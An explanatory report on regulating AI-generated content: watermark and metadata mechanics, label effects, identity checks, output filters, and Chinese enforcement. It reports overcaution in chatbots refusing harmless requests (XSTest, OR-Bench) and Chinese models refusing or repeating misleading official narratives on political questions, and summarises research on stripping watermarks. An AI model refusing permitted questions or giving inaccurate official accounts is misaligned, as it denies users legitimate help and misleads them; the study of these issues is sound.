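| **India** | Providers and large social networks | Audio, images, video | Visible and embedded | Routine editing | Loss of immunity |

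The labels differ in how much they help the authorities find a user. The European Commission advises that marking should not involve processing information about the content's creator. California generally bars verification tools from revealing personal information unless the person concerned consents. Marks in both places therefore identify the tool and not its user, so they don't offer the means of tracing a deepfake's maker that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want. In China, investigators could use the item number in the metadata to find an account if the provider's records link the two.

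### How signed metadata work

Metadata are information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date on a digital photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so providers sign the record cryptographically. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its labels go by the name Content Credentials. The process has four steps:

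1. The generator writes a record of which tool made the file, when, and what it did.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the picture.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. Software that checks the file computes the hash again and verifies the signature. If either check fails, someone has changed the picture or the record.

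A valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from, but it is stored in the file's metadata, separate from the pixels. It can be lost without anyone meaning to remove it, because a screenshot copies only the pixels and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the content itself. The best-known method for text comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, and adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens. Several words are often about equally suitable, so the text still reads normally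 but contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists without running the model. It counts the green tokens and computes

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γ*T* green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number. With 200 tokens and γ at 0.5, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If a text contains 130, *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high by chance about once in 90,000 times. This is good evidence about a single essay, but a platform that used this score as its threshold and scanned 10 million human-written posts of this length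 would wrongly flag about 110.

The evidence weakens quickly in shorter texts. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, but the text is only 50 tokens long, *z* falls to about 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach by chance. Rewriting half of the 200-token text lowers *z* just as much if the new half contains only the 50% of green tokens expected by chance. In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to recognize it, with the false-alarm rate set at one in 100,000. The method also has little room to favor green tokens where only one wording is correct, as in a date or a quotation.

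Watermarking does not seem to seriously reduce the quality of responses. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's researchers used a related method on nearly 20 million responses from its chatbot Gemini and found no meaningful difference in how users rated them.

One common design for marking images uses two neural networks. The first changes the pixels slightly to encode a hidden string of bits, and the second reads the string back. Suppose the string has 48 bits and the detector accepts any picture in which at least 41 match. An unmarked picture would pass by chance about once in 3 million times. A marked picture could lose seven bits to compression or cropping and still pass. Lowering the threshold would catch more damaged marks but also flag more unmarked pictures.

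The two layers in the EU's code, metadata and watermarks, complement each other. Metadata can hold a detailed, signed record but are easily lost. A watermark holds much less, but it often survives compression and can contain an identifier that can be used to find the lost record.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A file may have no mark because a camera made it, because the generator never added one, or because a platform or someone else removed it. A detector may also miss a mark that is there, since a provider's own tool often recognizes only that provider's marks.

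Suppose that 20 of every 100 pictures on a site are AI-made and that 30% of those still carry a readable mark. A detector finds those six, leaving 94 pictures without a mark, of which 14 are AI-made. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 20% to about 15%. If 90% of AI-made pictures carried a mark, the chance would fall to about 2%. Even then, the average would be misleading for the pictures that matter most, because someone who wants to deceive people will choose a tool that adds no mark or will try to remove the mark.

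A mark on a file indicates that a particular system helped make it, not that the content is false. A charity, for example, may have good reasons to illustrate a true story with a generated picture. Forgers can also sometimes copy a watermark onto an authentic photograph to discredit it.

### How many services comply, and what survives sharing

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible labeling of deepfakes in 18%. The study came more than a year before the EU's duty began, so it measures voluntary practice, but it suggests how much many providers had to change by December 2026.

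The marks that providers attach to outputs often fail to reach viewers. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, the *Washington Post* (2025) posted a single video from OpenAI's generator Sora that carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find it. In a larger audit, the online publication Indicator (2025) placed 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled about 30% of them, and even Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

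Those platforms had publicly promised to label AI content, but their promises were evidently not enough. The EU's marking duty does not cover this loss either, because a social network can discard the record after the provider has embedded it. California's rule for platforms addresses this gap, but it does not take effect until January 2027. China has had a similar rule since September 2025.

Watermarks can also be removed deliberately. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested a general attack on seven image watermarks, and even the most resistant remained detectable in at most 43% of cases. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can withstand every attacker who can judge the quality of an output and vary it without spoiling it. Watermarks are still useful, because most people who share a picture never try to remove them. But the proof means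 that California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" depends heavily on the qualification about technical feasibility, and that embedded labels will mostly identify content from people who are not trying to hide its origin.

### Do labels change what viewers believe?

Labeling content as AI-generated makes people more skeptical of it, even when it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The label lowered both the perceived accuracy of the headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". Honest publishers who label their work therefore lose some credibility, which gives them a reason to avoid the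 label where the law allows it.

Labeling an argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages on policy questions. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it, yet the messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. This is only limited evidence against labels, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a faked recording is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake.

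Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Some participants relied on the video when judging the person's guilt even though they accepted that it was fake.

Becker's worry about unlabeled content has indirect support. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Those warnings concerned accuracy rather than AI, so AI labels could have a weaker effect. If the effect is similar, a rule that leads to labels on only a third of synthetic content could make the other two thirds more convincing. Dropping the generator's visible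 label would not solve this problem, because California's platforms will start showing viewers the same information in 2027.

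## What must providers do to identify users and filter outputs?

Authorities can rarely tell from a label who asked for an output, and labels do not stop anyone from making one. Identity checks help trace the user and filters help block the output, but both interfere with lawful use more than labels do.

### Real names in China

Since 10 January 2023, China has required providers of "deep synthesis" services, which use software to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, to verify their users' real identities. Under Article 9 of the central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), they can do this with, for instance, a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. A provider may not let unverified users publish through its service.

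Providers can identify most users by phone number, because Chinese mobile operators must check a customer's identity document before activating a SIM card. Providers must also review what users enter and what the model produces, keep logs, and report unlawful content to the authorities. Providers are expected to impose their own penalties on users, from warnings to account closure.

If the boy in the school example had used a compliant Chinese service, the police could have used the item number in the picture's metadata to find his account, and the account to find a phone number registered to him or his parents. Article 21 requires the provider to help with data and technical support. In the economics example, this kind of traceability cut the necessary fine from €500,000 to €6,250.

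The rules do less to protect the person whose face or voice is edited. Under Article 14, a provider that offers such editing must prompt users to notify that person and obtain their consent, but the provider does not have to see the consent.

A verified name does not always reveal a user's age either, since a child may sign up with a parent's phone. China therefore added rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers have had to identify minors since 15 July 2026 and move them to a restricted mode with time limits and parental controls. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Where no other law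 sets a penalty, the maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if someone's life or health has been harmed, so a large company would probably worry more about an order to stop the service.

### Age checks elsewhere

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that carry pornography, including AI tools that generate it, to use "highly effective" age checks, but it does not require them to establish who their users are. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts methods such as matching a photo to an identity document, estimating age from a face, and checking with a bank or mobile operator, but not ticking a box. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for having no adequate age check. At that time the UK had no ban on the tool itself.

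In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A general chatbot would probably fall below that share. California chose a lighter method. Starting in 2027, anyone who sets up an account on a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the device will pass an age bracket to apps. Nobody has to show a document, so the result depends on a truthful answer. Australia's industry codes have required age checks since March 2026 for AI companions that can produce sexual content.

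Some AI companies introduced checks before any law required them to. Character.AI, a companion service facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the hours when they are active. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get stricter filters, and adults misclassified as minors can send a selfie to an outside verification company. Most adults therefore never have to prove their age, but OpenAI has to analyze every user's behavior.

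### What identity checks cost

Identity checks cost little money, and the larger burden falls on users. Suppose a check costs €1, lasts a year, and covers someone who makes 100 requests a month. That is less than a tenth of a cent per request, far below the 3.5 cents at which identity checks would cancel the saving in the economics example.

One drawback of identifying users is the risk of a data breach. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed identity-document photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to verify the real names of everyone who posted, and in 2011 hackers took the data of some 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012,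 finding no evidence that it had meaningfully reduced illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule covered posting rather than AI generation, but AI users can also switch to a foreign service.

Providers can reduce this risk by never receiving the document. The European Commission has developed an app that confirms to a website only that the user is over 18. China's online identity service, in operation since July 2025, can confirm a person's identity by giving the provider a code instead of a name or card number. The choice of design affects user liability, because police cannot use the European proof of age to find an offender, while the Chinese state can still connect the code to a person.

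The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so they can't pass a check that requires it. Estimating age from a face requires no document but is imprecise. In a 2024 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, one of the better programs was wrong by about three years on average, and errors were usually larger for women's faces. A service that wants to keep out 17-year-olds must therefore ask many people in their early twenties for further proof.

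The person using a verified account may also not be the person who registered it. China prohibits people from selling, renting or lending phone cards and internet accounts for unlawful purposes, which suggests that the trade is common. A borrowed account hardly matters in the school case, because a parent's phone number leads the police to the right household, but it matters a great deal in organized fraud, where the trail ends with someone who sold an account for a small sum. Real-name rules therefore probably work best against impulsive amateurs.

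### China's tests before release

Chinese providers must also show that their filters work before they publicly launch a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. They carry out a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 generative services by the end of 2024. Authorities in Shanghai have suspended services that skipped the assessment, as Li reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

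The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, describes the tests. It is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting registration. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including obscenity, discrimination, defamation, the use of someone's likeness without permission, incitement to subvert state power and "harming the national image".

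The provider first prepares a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates weekly, and several banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. It then has to pass three numerical tests:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to provoke risky content | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
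| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is unusual because it penalizes excessive caution, which counters the incentive that liability gives providers to refuse too much. With the minimum sample, a model may wrongly refuse up to 15 questions and still pass.

The difficulty of the tests depends on the question banks, which providers write themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models before registering them. The American research center that translated the standard considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

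After release, the Standardization Administration still requires providers to monitor what users enter and to announce a rule for suspending those who repeatedly enter unlawful or "unhealthy" material. Since the provider has verified these users, suspending them should be more effective than on a service where anyone can quickly open a new account.

### Bans on tools that undress people

The EU and the UK set no percentages. For intimate deepfakes, both have banned certain tools and let authorities and courts decide which safeguards are good enough.

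The EU's ban covers systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

A general image generator needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" such material and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about. The European Union's explanatory recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. As the state of the art advances, a filter that was adequate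 in 2026 may not be adequate in 2028.

The ban does not cover cartoons, pictures of people who can't be identified, or virtual fitting rooms that reveal no intimate parts. It also does not cover private individuals who use a tool at home, so any liability the boy faced would come from national criminal law.

The UK's ban took effect earlier, on 29 June 2026, and violating it can lead to a prison sentence. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offense to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. The court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use, so a provider can't avoid liability by writing "for entertainment only" on its website. Defendants have a defense if they prove they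 "took all reasonable steps" to prevent the creation of such images without the person's consent. Directors and managers who consented to or connived in the offense can be convicted along with the company.

| | EU ban | UK ban, adults | UK ban, child abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 | No start date set as of July 2026 |
| **Forbidden acts** | Placing on the market, putting into service, use by deployers | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | The same, and possession |
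| **Do safeguards excuse the provider?** | Yes, for systems with another purpose | Yes, if the defendant proves all reasonable steps | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 3 years in prison | 5 years in prison |

The EU's ban probably covers more ordinary image generators than British law does. It clearly covers a careless provider of a general image generator, whereas a British prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a reasonable person would see such a tool as one for making intimate images. The scandal over Grok's sexual deepfakes involved a general tool.

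Strict bans on child abuse material can hinder filter testing, because testers may have to generate the banned material to find out whether a model can produce it. The EU's clause allows testing by people with a legal right to do it. In Britain, ministers can authorize organizations to possess generators of such material for purposes such as testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

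Critics of the EU's ban disagree about what is wrong with it. The digital-rights group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), objects that legislators rushed it through although the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions, and that European companies may still export banned systems. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the ban to also cover both "gateway" sites, which link to nudify apps from pages about named people, and the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women. Only eight were shown in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two members appeared on gateway pages, which bears more directly on the proposal because the owners of such pages may never run a model themselves.

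Providers don't yet have final guidance on what counts as adequate. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports.

### Stopping known images

Filters on a model do nothing about pictures that already exist, so Britain relies on the services where people share them. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that certain services use "hash matching", a measure that took effect on 30 September 2026. Software turns a reported image into a short digital fingerprint, or hash, stores the hash in a database and compares later uploads with it. Unlike the hashes in signed metadata, these "perceptual" hashes stay similar when the picture does, so a resized copy still matches. StopNCII.org, the database that Ofcom treats as the benchmark, lets a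 victim create the hash on her own device, so she never has to send the picture to anyone.

A government minister told Parliament in June that the law expects services to use perceptual hash matching or "demonstrably equivalent tools" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and was investigating two adult sites (*Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). Several services were installing the StopNCII system, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK, which protects British viewers but leaves the pictures available elsewhere.

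Hash matching makes few mistakes because it detects only particular pictures, but this also means it cannot detect new ones. If the boy asks the app for a second image of the girl, that image's fingerprint will probably not match the first image's, and she can't report an image she doesn't know about. Only a classifier that can assess new content can catch it, and such classifiers make more mistakes.

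AI services themselves will face more of these duties. The Crime and Policing Act is set to bring chatbots under the UK's rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Ofcom can also order services to use accredited technology against terrorist content and child abuse material, but only after ministers approve minimum standards of accuracy. Ministers had not done so by mid-2026, according to Ofcom's account of its progress.

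### Why most blocked requests are lawful

The filter in the economics example wrongly refuses only 0.1% of lawful requests. That sounds precise, but each month it blocks 900 unlawful requests and about 10,000 lawful ones, so only about 8% of what it blocks is unlawful:

900 / (900 + 10,000) ≈ 0.08

Few blocked requests are unlawful because only one in 10,000 of all requests is. Even if the filter caught every unlawful request, only 9% of blocked requests would be unlawful. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the filter wrongly refused 0.01% of lawful requests, about 47% of blocked requests would be unlawful. If it wrongly refused 5%, the share would fall to about 0.2%. China's 5% limit applies to test questions on sensitive subjects, which most real requests don't involve, so it doesn't imply a share this low in daily use.

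Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what follows a block. If the user only has to rephrase, each mistake does little harm, and the filter was worth having in the economics example. If the provider closed the account or called the police after every block, about eleven out of twelve of those cases would involve a lawful request.

Waiting for repeated blocks, as China's standard does, reduces these errors. Suppose 100,000 lawful users each make 100 requests a month and the filter's mistakes are random. About 9,500 of them will have at least one request wrongly refused, but only about 15 will have three or more. A user who makes three unlawful requests has a 73% chance of being blocked all three times. Real mistakes are not random, because a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about abuse will set off the same filter repeatedly. A person should therefore review the requests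 before anyone suspends the account. At one minute each, reviewing all 10,900 blocked requests would take about 180 hours a month. That is affordable, but employees would be reading customers' private requests.

On a dedicated nudify site, by contrast, most requests are unlawful. If nine out of ten were, nearly everything the same filter blocked would be unlawful, and a complete ban would prevent little lawful use. Such a ban is therefore easier to justify for a nudify site than for a general image generator.

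### How often real filters make mistakes

Early chatbots refused too many harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared many models on a much larger set and found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Both tests use deliberately difficult questions, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often models refuse in ordinary use.

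Measurements on real traffic are more favorable. In January 2025 Anthropic described classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of adversarial test prompts from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later Anthropic reported a version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, half the error rate assumed for the image service. So the filter in the example is technically realistic, at least for a company with Anthropic's resources and a subject that few customers ask about. Sexual images are harder to filter because swimwear, medical pictures and art resemble forbidden material much more closely than a typical office request resembles a question about nerve gas.

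Other tests have found many harmful outputs that filters missed. In August 2025 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses on subjects such as self-harm and drugs to be harmful. The group chose the prompts and decided what counted as harm, and OpenAI has since begun estimating users' ages. *UnsafeBench* (Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that image classifiers trained on real photographs performed worse on AI-generated images, which are what a provider's output filter has to judge.

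These results don't support a single error rate that a regulator could write into law. Anyone who checks a filter needs both the share of unlawful requests it misses and the share of lawful ones it refuses, measured on realistic traffic, because a provider can reduce one by letting the other rise. China's standard covers both kinds of error, though it measures them on test questions.

### Political questions

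China's filtering duty covers political speech as well as fraud and abuse. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions, many times each. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

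The Chinese models probably censor more partly because they learned from Chinese websites that censors had already cleaned. But they also censored more when the researchers asked in English, where the training data should be more varied. This suggests that the companies also censor deliberately, which the registration tests give them good reason to do.

A model can refuse a third of such questions and still pass China's test for excessive caution. The Standardization Administration requires the "should answer" questions to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, but the provider can choose harmless questions about them. It can put a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings in the bank of questions the model should refuse. The cap also applies only to refusals, so a model can pass by giving the official account, even if that account is inaccurate.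 In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, but its result is consistent with the inaccuracies that Pan and Xu found.

Better classifiers would not reduce this kind of blocking, because the refusals are not errors under Chinese law. They follow from prohibitions as broad as the one on harming the nation's image, which leave a cautious provider to guess what officials will object to. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes relies on similar technology but is more specific. It lists which body parts count, requires a realistic picture of an identifiable person and exempts consensual images, so a provider can tell fairly well what it may still allow.

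## Whom has China punished under its provider rules?

China has enforced rules for AI providers for longer than most countries, and it publishes new sanction totals every few months. Most of these sanctions are against people who post AI-made content, and far fewer are against the companies that supply the tools. Some small providers have had an app taken down. The authorities warned ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ordered it to correct three products, and penalized the employees responsible.

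The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices handle most enforcement, often in campaigns lasting several months. They usually begin by summoning a company's managers to a talk and ordering them to correct the problem. They can also issue a warning, impose a fine, have app stores remove an app, or shut down the service. A summons alone is routine. According to PANews' *In 2025, the national cyberspace administration system held talks with 5,811 websites* (2026), officials held such talks with 5,811 websites and platforms in 2025, about 16 a day, on all subjects, not only AI.

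### The main actions since September 2025

The table lists the main actions the authorities have announced since the labeling rules took effect. "Users" here are holders of social media accounts, whether private individuals or businesses.

| Announced | Who | For what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25 Nov 2025** | Providers: "a batch of" apps | Missing AI labels | Summonses, warnings, orders to correct, removal from app stores or closure |
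| **12 Feb 2026** | Users: 13,421 accounts | Unlabeled and misleading AI content | Account penalties; deletion of 543,000 items |
| **March 2026** | Users: nearly 40,000 accounts | Low-quality or false AI content, illegal activity | Account removal; deletion of 708,000 posts |
| **28 April 2026** | Provider: ByteDance | Ineffective labels in three products | Summons, order to correct, warning, penalties for staff |
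| **By May 2026** | Users: over 98,000 accounts | Unlabeled AI content | Account removal |
| **6 July 2026** | Providers: over 14,000 AI products; users: 26,000 accounts; distributors: 1,300 goods listings, 9 open-source datasets | Unregistered models, weak filters, missing labels, poisoned data | Mostly unspecified; removal of listings and datasets; deletion of 6 million items |
| **2 Sept 2026** | Users: 49,000 accounts; providers and distributors: 2,400 sites and apps | False, violent or sexual content, impersonation, harm to minors | Mostly unspecified; deletion of 5.61 million items |
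| **15 Sept 2026** | Providers: two smaller companies | Missing labels; no security assessment | One service ordered offline; one warning |
| **6 Nov 2026** | Users: 3,961 accounts | AI impersonation of public figures | Unspecified account penalties; deletion of 47,000 items |
| **2 Dec 2026** | Users: about 30 accounts | AI-altered versions of classic films and series | Unspecified account penalties; deletion of nearly 9,400 videos |

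Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* lists the milder sanctions the regulator imposed on apps in November 2025. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) adds that the authorities shut down some apps. The regulator has not published how many apps it acted against.

In February the regulator also acted against people who post online. According to the technology news site TechNode, some had invented stories or staged false incidents with AI, and others had impersonated public figures. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) describes this as the first major action the regulator had disclosed since labels became mandatory. The social networks carried out the removals on the regulator's orders.

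The figures for March and May are less reliable than the others because they come from two automatically generated summaries in the OECD's database of AI incidents: *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026) and *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

The 2026 campaign had two phases. The first, from April to early July, came closest to a campaign against providers. The official notice, 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), lists unregistered models, inadequate filters and missing labels among its targets, along with data poisoning, the planting of false or harmful material in the data that models learn from. For both products and accounts, the notice uses the verb *chuzhi*, "to deal with". The same state portal's German report, *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), says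 products were "removed" and accounts "blocked", which is stronger than the original. 新华网's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) shows that, in a separate drive against unlabeled staged videos, the regulator used *chuzhi* for both muting and closing accounts. Some of the 26,000 accounts may therefore have been muted for a few weeks and then resumed posting.

The second phase concentrated on harmful content. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists 23 accounts and four AI services as examples, with most letters of their names masked. The four services offered chatbot characters whose pictures, profiles or conversations contained sexual content or other material harmful to minors. Operators that refused to correct this faced a warning, a fine, removal or closure, but the regulator did not publish which operator received which penalty.

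### What happened to ByteDance

*China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator announced action over three ByteDance products on 28 April 2026. They were Jianying, a video editor sold abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, which lets people create AI characters and talk to them; and Jimeng, which generates images and videos. The regulator said that none of the three labeled AI content effectively, and it found violations of the Cybersecurity Law, the rules on generative AI and the labeling rules. Local officials summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the products, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. Reuters notes that the regulator gave no details. The announced measures did not include a fine for the company or a suspension of any product.

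Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) treats the announcement as a public shaming. Publicity may well have been the main penalty, since the regulator named ByteDance's products in full but masked the names of the small services in September.

A smaller company was punished more harshly for a similar failure. 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a Sichuan company whose mini-program, a small app inside the messaging service WeChat, offered AI chat and image generation without adding visible labels or the required metadata. Regulators ordered the program offline. The company had also skipped its security assessment, so the two cases are not quite alike. However, a Jiangsu company that also skipped the assessment, for two websites that resold access to other companies' models, received only a warning and an order to make corrections. Company size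 therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Large companies otherwise appear in the notices mainly as helpers. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that four months after the warning to ByteDance, the regulator listed ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and chatbots from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu among the services that had tightened their labeling and their review of training data. The regulator depends on these companies to find and delete content, which may make it reluctant to punish them heavily. Large companies may also comply better than small ones because they can afford compliance departments.

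### Do rules for providers end in closed accounts?

Officials act mostly against user accounts when they look for harmful content, but against proportionally more providers when they look for unregistered or unlabeled services. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, they dealt with fewer than two accounts for every AI product, compared with about 20 for every website or app in the second. In the first phase of the previous year's campaign, which also covered labeling, they dealt with about 3,700 accounts and 3,500 products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

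The 14,000 AI products of the first phase include "agents", which are often chatbot characters that someone has set up on a larger company's platform, so the total overstates the number of AI companies. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 generative services that had completed registration by the end of October, and another 955 applications that use a registered model. Officials acted against more than six times as many products as these two groups combined. Most of the products they acted against were probably agents, mini-programs and unregistered apps.

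Many users whose accounts were closed had broken their own duty to declare AI-made content, so a closure does not always punish a user for a provider's failure. The penalty is harsher for a seller with a million followers, who loses a business, than for a teenager with a new account, who loses very little.

Fines with a published amount are rare. In September 2025 authorities in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan (roughly $22,000) and confiscated its illegal gains, according to another automatic summary, OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). The case concerned unauthorized marketing that used AI imitations of Yu, a well-known supermarket owner. The company used AI to sell things, so the fine is weak evidence of how the authorities treat the suppliers of models.

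Jiang (2025) reports in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* that platforms had punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonating public figures by mid-November 2025. A year later, officials announced action against another 3,961. 新华网's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) describes accounts that cloned famous voices to advertise goods, and two that spread false claims, including one that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. All 14 published examples are accounts, and although the regulator promised action against platforms with serious problems, it named none.

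### Higher fines since January 2026

The weak sanctions against providers partly reflect the law. Like the labeling rules, China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, leave penalties to other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can only warn or publicly criticize a provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. ByteDance's treatment closely matches these measures.

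An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. For the first time it has an article on AI, though that article carries no penalty. The more practical change concerns companies that fail to stop or delete content that the law forbids:

| | Before 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **First violation** | Order to correct, warning | The same or public criticism, and possibly a fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan |
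| **Refusal to correct, or a serious violation** | 100,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan |
| **Especially serious consequences** | No separate level | 2–10 million yuan |
| **Managers and staff responsible** | 10,000–100,000 yuan | 50,000–1 million yuan, for serious violations |

Officials can now fine a company without waiting for it to ignore an order. But these fines might not apply to a pure labeling failure, because a harmless picture without a label is not forbidden content. The September cases are consistent with this reading. Six of the eight cybersecurity or personal data cases ended in a fine, but neither of the two AI cases did.

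Even the new maximum fine, roughly $1.5 million, is small for a large company. Chinese regulators can impose far larger fines under other laws. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, mainly over its handling of personal data. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against the developers of the companion app AlienChat.

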